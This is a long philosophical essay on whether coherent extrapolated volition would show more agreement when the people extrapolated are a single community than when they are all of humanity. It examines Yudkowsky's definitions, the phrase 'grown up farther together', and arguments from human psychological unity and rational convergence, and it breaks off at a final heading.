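# Whether Extrapolated Volitions Agree More Within a Community Than Across Humanity

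## Extrapolated volition and the question of whose wishes are extrapolated

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would estimate what all living humans would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had the character they aspire to, and it would act on those wishes where they strongly agree. It is far from obvious that so many people, with such different upbringings, would agree on much even after these improvements. Perhaps the members of a community, who share a history, a language and institutions but not necessarily a state, would agree more.

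### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, and Fred will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise when he opens it.

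The step from request to volition is so short in this case that people skip it and say "Fred wants box B", but it gets longer as the question gets harder. If Fred is instead a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is how to program a benevolent superintelligence, he would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and possibly a better brain. Fred would probably produce different programs in different possible futures. His present wishes still have some bearing, since he would not want a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips.

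A volition can't be measured directly, so someone has to choose a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, that uses facts about Fred and the world to estimate what Fred would want. Calling a procedure extrapolation doesn't make it a sensible one. Someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read his will from the movement of the leaves, and call that extrapolation too. A claim about what a person or a group "would want" therefore always depends on a procedure, and two sensible procedures may give different answers for Fred.

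### The clauses of the definition

In the 2004 wording, CEV is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

The box example illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week of thought. He extends the phrase to include thinking better as well as longer.

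Yudkowsky illustrates the clause "more the people we wished we were" with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of hatred one day, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The standard comes from Fred's own ideal of himself. This matters for agreement between people because ideals of character differ too. Where they differ because of upbringing, the clause could preserve the difference under extrapolation.

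The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings social interaction into the extrapolation. Whether it already presupposes a community is a separate question.

Two more clauses limit action to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The final two clauses give people a say over the procedure. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, the AI works out which of his desires Fred would want it to count. It can also rewrite or replace its own procedure if the extrapolated people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore describes CEV as an initial dynamic, which is used to find out what arrangement humanity wants and may then be replaced by that arrangement.

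Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopaedia entry in which Yudkowsky later restated the idea, gives a plainer list of conditions that leaves out growing up together. People would know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The entry uses "want*" for what people would want under these conditions.

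### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolating a single person's volition can produce a wrong or vague result. Yudkowsky offers three measures of these problems, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

Spread is the degree to which a volition is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes. Your volition about a banana is spread out if the best possible forecast gives you a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. Someone unsure what sort of person to become is also unsure about hundreds of later decisions, but someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if they were nicer.

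Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, someone has a muddled volition about bananas if they would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if they were not offered one.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and it also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. The starting point, Fred's actual decision, is called "ground zero". At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained his volition to him. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

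### When wishes cohere

Coherence, unlike those measures, applies to many volitions at once. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point, with no strong disagreement to counter it. It rises as more people actively agree and as they care more or have a more settled philosophy behind the wish. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The Arbital entry keeps this idea, with the example that a small minority who care intensely about animals should be able to prevent cruelty that most people would gain little from.

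How much coherence the AI needs depends on the action it would take. Modest consensus is enough to rule out one narrow set of futures, since nearly everything else stays open, but steering everyone into one narrow future takes far more. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be conservative about "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'", and in his proposal distance and spread weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

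Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demotes these rules to "auxiliary dynamics", which humanity might choose to live under but which need not be part of the AI's starting procedure. He had come to worry that a standing requirement of compromise would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace with something better. The definition therefore does not specify how much agreement is enough. Two groups can still be compared, because that requires only judging which one agrees more.

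CEV does not require agreement about everything, and *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) warns against reading it that way. Arbital's standard example is that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Extrapolating a community instead of all humanity gains nothing on questions like the first, where agreement is already nearly complete, and there is little reason to want more agreement on toppings. The comparison is interesting for the many questions between these extremes, such as the authority of religion or the claims of family against those of strangers.

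In the 2004 definition, an extrapolation converges when its outcome is predictable, and wishes cohere when people agree. Suppose a people would end up unanimous about one of two constitutions, with accidents of debate deciding which. Their wishes cohere in each possible future, but the extrapolation does not converge, and the AI ought to leave both options open. If instead half of them would certainly want the first constitution and half the second, the outcome is predictable even though people disagree. Yudkowsky does not keep to this distinction in his answers to questions, where he writes of volitions "converging" when he seems to mean that people come to agree. For comparing groups, the useful sense of convergence is a third one, the shrinking of differences between people's wishes as extrapolation proceeds. Coherence is the strong agreement that exists at a given point in that process.

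### The extrapolation base

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. In 2004 Yudkowsky took it to be the billions of humans then alive, and on Arbital he defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple and obvious default. This boundary is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without bargaining. It includes small children and tribes that have never had contact with the outside world, because ignoring powerless people who will have to live in the resulting future seems worse than ignoring the dead. It excludes the dead and other mammals because they can still be added later if the extrapolated volitions of the living favour it, while including them from the start might make an error permanent.

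Those arguments concern fairness and avoiding a fight over the controls, and they do not depend on the living agreeing with one another more than a smaller group would. The entry comes closest to that issue in a passage about Alice and Bob, who each expect their own extrapolated volition to differ from the other's. Alice has little basis for asking Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support hers unless they believe it is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. At that point, the entry suggests, they may as well extrapolate everyone. But a community base rests on that same kind of belief. If Alice, Carol, Dennis and Evelyn grew up under the same institutions and Bob did not, they may have some reason to expect her volition to be closer to theirs. The entry leaves room for this possibility by conceding that humans probably do not all carry the same implicit moral questions.

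The claim is best put as a comparison between the results of applying the same extrapolation procedure to all living humans and to the members of a community. It holds if the community's extrapolated volitions cohere more than humanity's do. This doesn't require complete agreement within the community or hopeless division across humanity. A community's small size alone is not enough to explain greater agreement. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would disagree, pair by pair, about as much as the world does, although other measures of agreement behave differently. If a community does agree more, the reason has to be something its members share.

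### Three questions

Arguments about CEV often slide between three separate questions.

1. Does one person's extrapolation have a definite result? Spread and muddle are the obstacles, and they would remain if that person were the only one alive.
2. Do the members of a group agree with one another once extrapolated?
3. Do different groups agree with each other?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Every member of a community might have a definite volition, yet those volitions might conflict. Two communities might each be close to unanimous and want opposite things. Or both might be divided over the same issue in the same proportions, so that the communities are alike overall even though neighbours in each disagree. Yudkowsky considers a humanity that falls into two coherent blocs, 80% and 20%, of which the larger votes to disenfranchise the smaller. His blocs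 differ in how much they care about being good to others, and nothing in the example suggests that they live in different countries. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise observes that people disagree about values both within and across cultures, and that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a collective will. A community base has the advantage only if members agree more with each other than with outsiders, so the claim is partly about how communities differ.

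*Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to CEV for treating values as a single coherent set to be discovered, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. The 2026 statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of the values it wants those models to have also leaves open whether values would converge. If no universal ethics binds every rational agent, Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would reach through growth they endorse. If there is no such basin either, the standard becomes the document's own ideals, as people already committed to them would refine them. This fallback relies on a smaller group, whose members share ideals but not necessarily a history or a language.

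Nobody can observe the answer to any of the three questions. Yudkowsky writes that, ideally, one would insert new knowledge into a mind, have it think for a year, and see what it believed after fifty years of growing up, and would do this for everybody at once, including their effects on each other. He expects at best a statistical estimate for a whole population, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He allows that no definite answer may exist even in principle, and that humanity may not want anything coherent. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AI on accuracy, honesty and similar preconditions of almost any goal, points out that external checks are possible today for its standards of accuracy and competence but not for CEV's output. Surveys record what people want before any extrapolation, and even experiments that give participants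 new facts and several days of discussion take them only a short distance from that starting point.

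## What "had grown up farther together" means

The phrase "had grown up farther together" is the only part of the definition of CEV that could be read as restricting it to people who already share an upbringing. If Yudkowsky had meant that restriction, extrapolating all of humanity would misuse CEV, and extrapolating a single community would be the natural choice.

Yudkowsky explains the phrase mainly by what it excludes: the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably deal with other people, so a forecast that ignored this would describe someone who will never exist. He also wants the extrapolation to include the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where "memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person.

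These two reasons have slightly different implications. An accurate forecast would include every influence people have on each other, good or bad, while a concern for niceness would require leaving some out. Yudkowsky accepts leaving some out. The extrapolated volitions may judge some influences not worth following, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show, and he later adds that social forces are included "if we want them to be".

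Solitude would not be a neutral baseline. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley argued in *Social Process* (1918) that a person's energy and character develop only through communication and adjustment with the people and conditions around them. If he was right, solitude has shaped the Fred in the padded cell, and that Fred has no better claim to be the real one than a Fred shaped by other people.

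### Three readings

On a continuation reading, the extrapolated people already share an upbringing, and the AI works out where it would lead. On a construction reading, they may share nothing yet, and the AI imagines a common upbringing for them. On a modelling reading, the phrase only requires the AI to model some kind of social interaction.

The word "farther" supports reading the phrase as continuation, since people can hardly grow up farther together unless they have already begun. Yudkowsky also writes of the answer he would give if he "had grown up farther with you all". "You all" probably means everyone, since on the next page he describes his "friends and fellows" as the six billion people then alive, though it could refer to a small circle of readers.

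A longer passage makes the continuation reading hard to defend. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew, representing Yudkowsky, in the same position. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore it. They need advice that each side would want the other to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who had grown up "farther together with humanity", and to include the whole world because they could not get him to include only Islam. Yudkowsky uses the phrase here even though the two sides have no common institutions and consider each other wicked. It could not apply to them if it required a shared upbringing in the ordinary sense.

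The construction reading has two versions. The AI might imagine a different past in which everyone went to school together, or it might start with people as they are and add shared years. The second version better fits how Yudkowsky writes about growing up, which he usually treats as something adults still have ahead of them. Humanity will "grow up farther" as it makes more decisions, and he hopes he can someday "grow up and vote". He also insists that extrapolation starts from "the foothills of your current self". Fred would therefore begin the added years as an adult with a language, loyalties and beliefs about the world, and he would keep anything that childhood had fixed permanently.

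The padded-cell passage requires only modelling, and an AI could satisfy it by letting each person interact with their own neighbours. The phrase "together with humanity" requires more, because it includes people Fred would otherwise never meet. Modelling is therefore the requirement that the text supports most firmly. The two passages in which Yudkowsky applies the formula to himself support construction, with all of humanity taking part. Little supports continuation except the word "farther", which makes sense if humanity as a whole has already begun to grow up together.

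The readings have different consequences for the extrapolation base. Continuation would exclude people without a shared upbringing, so humanity might need many separate extrapolations. Construction permits any base and, over time, gives its members a common history, which is part of what distinguishes a community. A community's initial advantage in agreement might therefore shrink as the extrapolation proceeds, though it need not disappear. Modelling also permits any base, and how much its members would agree is a question of fact.

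The people whose wishes count need not be the only people who take part in the interaction. Icelanders trade with foreigners, read their books and marry them. An extrapolation in which Icelanders met only Icelanders would put a whole people in a padded cell. A more faithful one would include foreigners as influences, even if only Icelanders' volitions counted at the end. The padded-cell passage is therefore a reason not to isolate a community during extrapolation, but it does not rule out a community base.

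### Fred and Greta

Fred, the hunter-gatherer from the earlier example, shares no language or institutions with Greta, a notary in Hamburg. They might disagree about whether someone with a job to give away should prefer a cousin to a better-qualified stranger. Fred might think refusing the cousin would be a betrayal, while Greta thinks hiring the cousin would be corrupt. Someone has to decide how Fred and Greta meet before an AI can extrapolate fifty years of them growing up together.

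The AI first has to decide who Fred and Greta will live among. If Fred moves to Hamburg alone, he hears Greta's opinion from almost everyone, including people he depends on. If Greta moves to Fred's islands alone, she relies on his cousins for food. They could instead meet with equal numbers of companions. The AI can't avoid the choice by introducing everyone to everyone. Spending one minute with each of eight billion people would take Fred about 15,000 years without sleep, so in fifty years he would meet roughly one person in three hundred.

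The order of events matters too. Fred could learn how hiring relatives has damaged public services before or after he meets Greta. Greta could also learn before they meet how relatives keep each other alive through a bad season when there is no insurance. Learning either fact beforehand would change how their first conversation goes, and a bad first conversation might prevent a second.

Language is also a problem, because the German word for what Fred proposes, *Vetternwirtschaft* (roughly "cousin economy"), expresses disapproval, while Fred's language might have only a word for looking after one's own. An interpreter would have to choose between these, and a language invented for the occasion would also need a word for the practice.

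The AI also needs rules for the encounter. Elders might speak first, or everyone might get equal time. A vote might settle disputes, or the two might have to bargain until both are satisfied. If the rules let Fred go home, the two might never grow up together.

A toy calculation shows how the result could depend on these decisions. Put Fred's view at 0 and Greta's at 1. In each conversation, Fred moves towards Greta by a fraction *f* of the gap between them, and Greta moves towards Fred by a fraction *g*. If *f* and *g* are positive and add up to less than 1, each conversation leaves a fraction 1 − *f* − *g* of the previous gap. Adding up Fred's movements gives the point at which they finally agree:

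*f* + *f*(1 − *f* − *g*) + *f*(1 − *f* − *g*)² + … = *f* / (*f* + *g*)

Suppose they speak German, and Fred, struggling in a foreign language, moves by 0.6 of the gap while Greta moves by 0.2. They end up at 0.75, much closer to Greta's original view. If they speak Fred's language and the fractions swap, they end up at 0.25. They agree completely in both cases, but on different views. Real people may not move at all, or may move apart. Still, the example shows that agreement after a shared upbringing need not reveal a wish both people had all along. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, makes the related complaint in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that the phrase obscures how hard it is to bring divergent ideals together.

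Yudkowsky generally treats this kind of uncertainty as spread and leaves options open. The AI could run Fred and Greta under many arrangements and act only on what nearly all of them produce. Someone would still have to decide which arrangements are reasonable, and a wider selection would probably leave less for the AI to act on. A community might have an advantage here. Two notaries from Hamburg already share a language and familiar rules of debate, so their extrapolation involves fewer arbitrary choices. It may therefore have less spread, although the notaries could still disagree.

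Yudkowsky recognises that rules of interaction are a choice, and he uses this point to argue against simply giving every individual what their own volition favours. The programmers would then have to fix the rules between individuals, and nobody could correct a mistake later. In a collective extrapolation, people can rewrite the rules, but they will already have grown up under the first version. He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different stable results, and he is content with any of them as long as the future is a nice place to live.

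### Whether this is assimilation

In the German version, Fred comes most of the way to Greta's view. Whether that is assimilation depends on why he changed his mind. He may have learned something about public services that would have persuaded him in any language, or he may have given in because everyone around him agreed with Greta and he was tired of being the exception. The AI could test this by making Greta the newcomer on Fred's islands. If Fred still reaches the same opinion, the size of Greta's group probably had little to do with it.

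Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion to the entry on CEV, makes a similar distinction for a single person, between valid arguments and "arguments that merely change our minds". Its extreme example of the second kind is a rotating pattern of pixels that effectively hacks a human brain. Pressure to conform is milder and much more common. It is also harder to classify, because people often both learn from a majority and yield to it.

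Parts of the 2004 proposal could protect Fred. He has a say in which of his desires count, so he could exclude wishes that came only from loneliness. If present-day Fred would find his extrapolated opinion incomprehensible, that distance also gives the AI a reason for caution. But Yudkowsky leaves the judgement of which social influences are worth extrapolating to "our CEV", which is collective. If most people live more like Greta than like Fred, people like her may decide which pressures on Fred were fair.

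Yudkowsky also considers deliberate assimilation a real possibility. In his example of two unequal blocs, the larger one might make sure the smaller one grows up to share its selfishness. But he won't write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because programmers who fix the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The most he allows is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the result and can switch the AI off.

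Yudkowsky also thinks that people may sometimes shape others without their consent. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. That aim comes from genes and parents. Yudkowsky would rather let a majority of extrapolated volitions decide such cases than give each infant exactly what its own mind implies. Fred is an adult with a way of life, so the case for overriding him is much weaker, but Yudkowsky gives no rule for deciding when overriding someone is justified.

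Growing up together therefore need not mean assimilation, but the phrase does not rule it out. The danger is greatest if people's contact with each group depends on its size, because Fred's people would then be a minority in almost every conversation. Extrapolating from one community instead of all humanity reduces the danger but does not remove it, since communities have minorities too.

### Why the phrase cannot choose the group

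To work out what we would want if we had grown up farther together, the AI must first know who "we" are. Extrapolating exactly those people who would form a community after growing up together doesn't avoid this problem. Many different groups might become communities after enough shared years, and the AI would have to choose some groups before it could find out.

Yudkowsky discusses this kind of circle with an invented word. You can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, but you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more, ask the wiser person who results the same question, and repeat until the answer stops changing. The same method could work for groups if the AI extrapolated some first group, asked whom its members want to include, and then extrapolated the new group. Other mammals could join humanity's base in this way.

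Repeating the process avoids the logical circle, but the result still depends on the first group. If the process starts with humanity, and humanity would want to keep everyone, it stops there. If it starts with a sect whose members would want only each other however much they learned, it stops with the sect. A group can also shrink if a majority votes to exclude the rest. The choice of the first group needs a justification that doesn't depend on the phrase about growing up together, such as fairness or the al-Qaeda programmers' search for advice that both sides could accept.

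A community base can avoid circularity because history, language and institutions are present facts. Identifying who speaks Icelandic, for example, requires no extrapolation. The circularity returns if someone draws the boundary around whichever people turn out to agree, since a group chosen for its agreement will naturally agree more than humanity does.

Yudkowsky permits a limited search for coherence. If the AI finds none, it may extrapolate farther or evaluate the steps in another order. The search does not include choosing whose volitions to extrapolate. If the programmers reject the first result altogether, he would let them consider a different base, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He suggests at most three tries, and he would call it gerrymandering to search for the solution that suits one programmer.

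### The later wording on Arbital

Apart from the missing shared upbringing, each improvement in the 2004 definition has a counterpart in Arbital's list.

| 2004 wording | Arbital's conditions |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought faster | Thought as fast as the AI and considered all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or ability to change themselves |
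| Had grown up farther together | No equivalent |

The omission could be shorthand, because the entry introduces its list with "roughly" and does not mention dropping anything. But the companion entry gives the same three directions for an individual and also leaves out growing up together. The copy of Arbital's CEV entry on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, includes edits up to August 2023 and still lacks the phrase. Even in 2004, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why extrapolation might reduce disagreement included better knowledge, better thinking and changes in which impulses and decisions count, but not a shared upbringing.

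Some social influence remains, because considering all the arguments includes considering other people's. The companion entry gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about how revenge affects civilisation changes their mind. Only one person changes in that example, whereas growing up together suggests that both people would.

Elsewhere, Arbital warns that an AI should not simply simulate history to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years. The AI would influence the result, and without the AI people might accidentally have blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. The entry focuses instead on changes that come from new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding. It does not discuss growing up together in this context, but the same concern applies, because a shared upbringing can change people's values for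 reasons unrelated to facts, arguments or self-understanding.

Leaving out the phrase removes the need to choose Fred's companions, his language and the rules of debate. The order in which he considers the arguments could still affect his conclusions, so some choices remain. Fred would also reach those conclusions alone, somewhat as he would in the padded cell, though with much more information.

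Arbital's wording suggests that the AI extrapolates each person separately and then looks for agreement. In that version, extrapolation doesn't require a community, and moving from a species-wide base to a community base changes only whose volitions the AI compares, not what Greta's volition is. In the 2004 version, Greta might come to want different things if she grew up farther with Hamburg alone than if she grew up farther with all humanity. A comparison of the two bases would then have to keep the people each person grows up with the same, for example by letting everyone take part in both extrapolations. Otherwise, a difference in agreement could come from either the choice of members or their imagined upbringing. Surveys of separate individuals are therefore more relevant to Arbital's version, and experiments on discussion are more relevant to the 2004 version.

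## The view that all of humanity would largely agree

Extrapolating all of humanity at once makes most sense if human disagreement is mostly shallow. If people quarrel because they have their facts wrong, or because of anger they will later regret, they might want much the same things once their volitions are extrapolated. Extrapolating only one community would then add little agreement. Yudkowsky makes a case of this kind in reply to people who asked how the AI would force individual volitions to cohere. He answers that it wouldn't, but gives several reasons to expect some coherence anyway.

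### Disputes that extrapolation could settle

Extrapolation might remove four sources of disagreement. People may guess differently about a plain fact, or solve a problem badly. They may act on impulses that would have less influence on the people they wish they were. They may also have made decisions they would not want an extrapolation to include.

One of Yudkowsky's examples of mutual hatred is Belfast. A hypothetical Catholic shopkeeper there, Declan, refuses to hire Protestants such as Ruth. He believes Protestants burned down his father's shop, but an electrical fault started the fire. He expects his refusal to make Protestant employers treat Catholics better, though a week's thought would show him that they will only retaliate. He also enjoys the revenge and is ashamed of enjoying it. At a funeral, he once swore never to forgive, an oath he would be glad to see ignored. If all of this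 were corrected, Declan might have no quarrel left with Ruth.

The same corrections can also start disputes. Yudkowsky writes that knowing more increases coherence, but if Ruth's brother burned down the shop and Declan had always blamed the wiring, learning the truth would give Declan a new grievance. Thinking longer might also convince him that he had let his rivals off too easily. Whether extrapolation settles more disputes than it starts depends on what people are wrong about, which we can't learn from the list alone.

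### Whether hatreds cancel out

Yudkowsky's other reason is that goodwill toward everyone adds up when people's wishes are combined, whereas mutual hatreds work against each other. He writes that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, as do Israelis and Palestinians, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone.

For example, suppose a city has 600 Protestants and 400 Catholics. Half of each group hates the other group and wants to expel it, while the other half has no opinion about expelling it. Everyone opposes their own expulsion.

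| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Expel the Catholics | 300 | 400 |
| Expel the Protestants | 200 | 600 |
| Keep the hospitals open to everyone | 1,000 | 0 |

Both expulsions fail and the hospitals stay open. The people facing expulsion probably also care more about it than those who want to expel them. Yudkowsky also thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

The result depends partly on the size of each group. With 900 Protestants and 100 Catholics, 450 people would favour expelling the Catholics and only 100 would oppose it. Strong feeling among the Catholics and a high standard for drastic action might still protect them, but the two groups' hatreds no longer cancel out. If both groups also hate a small third group, their hatred adds up just as goodwill does.

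Affection can cancel out too. Suppose nobody in the city hates anyone, but half the people want it to join Ireland and half want it to stay in the United Kingdom, both out of love for their relatives and traditions. The city can't do both. Similarly, two missionaries of different faiths might love everyone and want to save everyone's soul, but disagree about how. General goodwill may lead people to agree that everyone should live well without agreeing on what that involves.

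Cancellation also does not show that humanity would agree more than a community. In the original city, extrapolating only the Protestants leaves 300 people in favour of expelling the Catholics and nobody against. The Protestants agree more than the whole city does on this question because the people who would object are excluded. Extrapolating all of humanity has the advantage of blocking some hostile wishes that a community would agree on.

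Yudkowsky guesses that people's volitions at a medium distance are more likely to agree the more obvious the need is, which suggests they would agree on emergencies first. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of morality for everyone to find. He suspects that most people in every culture wish they were better people, but calls his intuitive evidence for this worthless.

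### One evolved mind

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the hope of agreement a firmer basis in biology. Its argument starts from complex adaptations, which are traits that need many genes working together. Such traits evolve one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, natural selection can't favour B much until nearly everyone has A. A third gene can then build on both. By the time the trait is complex, almost every member of the species has the genes for it.

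Suppose a capacity needs ten genes, and each person has an independent 50% chance of carrying each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would probably not inherit the full set, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Selection can therefore do little to spread the capacity unless most of the genes are already common.

If human minds consist of such adaptations, people everywhere should have much the same emotions and abilities. *Human universal*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, lists joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise as emotions that people in every known culture seem to have. It also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of more than a hundred traits found in every culture ever studied.

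People can have the same emotions without having the same wishes. Yudkowsky tries to connect the two in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), where Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. He treats Bob's morality as something like a short computer program with a very long output. Bob can be mistaken about the output because he has not worked it all out. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or confused ideas about consciousness. He may reject his Christian upbringing as a moral guide without noticing that it still influences him, or wrongly believe that God's word determines what is right. If Sally's program is similar enough to Bob's, at least one of them is making a mistake that better information and argument could correct.

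Yudkowsky extends this even to psychopaths. A psychopath who understood his condition and would choose to take a pill to cure it still shares a moral frame of reference with other people. Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to claim that two people have nothing to argue about and merely pursue different goals, and that this claim is better kept for a machine whose only goal is paperclips. But Bob and Sally concede that their programs might differ. People who argue usually assume that the other person could come to agree, but they would assume this even if it were false.

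One commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* asks whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. The example is useful because it involves a lasting difference in what people want that is neither a mistake nor a defect. Other commenters suspect that many ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths.

Identical minds can even want opposite things. In the Belfast example, Declan and Ruth may both have the ordinary human tendency to favour their own side, and clash because of it. A universal capacity may also vary in strength. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but one person may feel so much more of it than another that they weigh the same suffering differently.

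Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, presents a genetic version of this objection in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010). He summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a controversial book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but they argue that small changes can spread quickly and have large effects. Their clearest case is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for it 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, but about 80% of people there have it today. They think selection may have changed temperament in the same way, for instance by making farming peoples more submissive to rulers.

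The evidence about milk digestion is much better than the evidence about temperament. In his summary, Sotala concedes that the functions of many recently spread gene variants are unknown, and he cites no measured difference in values that any of them causes. About 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups. Cochran and Harpending answer that most variation among dogs also lies within breeds, yet breeds behave very differently from one another. But people bred dogs deliberately for their behaviour. Even if Cochran and Harpending were right about human populations, the differences would follow ancestry and might not match communities, whose members share a language and institutions.

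Some critics go further and reject the idea of a universal human nature. Machery (2008) quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin, who calls human nature "a superstition", and the philosopher David Buller, who considers the idea opposed to a truly evolutionary view of our species. However, agreement under extrapolation would only require people alive now to be similar enough in what drives their wishes, which is a weaker condition than a fixed human nature.

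Experience is probably a bigger obstacle than genes. It may permanently give people some terminal values, meaning things they want for their own sake. Commenters on the forum post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) discuss this using the example of acquired tastes. Beer tastes bad to most people at first, but someone who keeps drinking it may come to love it, while someone who never starts won't miss it. After reflection, both can be content with the preference that resulted from their history. The commenter who gives this example suspects that good and evil may be acquired tastes as well.

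Another commenter replies that tastes rest on hidden beliefs about what a thing will deliver, and change when those beliefs do. After taking a prescribed opioid, this person thought about it for a month, but then decided it wasn't worth wanting and did not even enjoy it the next time. This account is plausible for drugs but harder to apply to a love of one's native landscape or a sense of what one owes one's parents, because it is unclear what false belief a person would have to give up. If upbringing fixes such values permanently, people with a common upbringing would share many values that humanity as a whole would not.

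### Whether reason alone would bring people together

Agreement may not depend on human biology or upbringing at all. Richard Chappell, the philosopher whose criticism Yudkowsky answers with Bob and Sally, comments that morality by its nature involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. Michael Smith had developed a similar idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which Hubin (1999) sets out and criticises in *Converging on values*.

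According to Smith, a person has a normative reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. The conditions about belief resemble "knew more" in CEV. Correct deliberation includes finding means to one's ends, but Smith thinks its most important part is trying to fit one's desires into a coherent and unified whole. He expects that all rational agents who did this would end up sharing at least some desires about how to act in given circumstances, and he thinks that if they wouldn't, there are no normative reasons.

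Hubin grants that this could work in favourable cases. Suppose two people at first care about their friends but not about strangers. When they try to make their desires systematic, neither finds a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to care about everyone. But suppose a third person wants other people to suffer, for its own sake. He can organise his desires around that aim just as systematically, and true beliefs about pain may only make him better at causing it. Hubin sees no reason he would ever agree with the other two.

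Smith needs a stronger premise to persuade him. Smith claims that what a person would want after full rational deliberation "in no way depends on what my actual desires are to begin with", because reason itself determines the answer. Humeans, who follow the philosopher David Hume, reject this. They think reasoning starts from desires a person already has, so people with different ultimate desires may reason faultlessly and still disagree. Smith accepts a Humean account of what moves people to act, but not of what they have reason to do.

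Humeans can still accept that learning can change ultimate desires. Hubin gives the example of someone who loves dangerous sports, discovers that they frighten his family, and tries to lose his taste for them. But he changes because he also cares about his family. The same discovery would give no such reason to someone who didn't care about his family.

CEV does not need Smith's premise and does not fit well with it, since the extrapolation begins with the desires people actually have. Smith has to show that every conceivable rational agent would converge, whereas CEV with a species-wide base requires only that humans would. Hubin allows that human convergence could result from "a lucky fact about human nature", which would be enough for Yudkowsky but would not save Smith's theory. For example, perhaps nobody wants suffering for its own sake, or those who do also have desires that would eventually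 lead them away from it. Humans may also be naturally inclined to reach consensus with people they deal with.

Hubin says he is very pessimistic about actual humans as well, and two of his arguments apply to them. The first is that reflection may enlarge small differences. Two people might begin with slightly different views on how steeply taxes should rise with income. As they learn more and look for principles behind their views, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of free markets. The second is that the same desires might be unified in several equally good ways, so two people who start out identical might end up wanting different things without either making a mistake. Both arguments weaken the case for agreement across humanity, but they also apply to neighbours in a single town.

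### The extrapolation of one bad man

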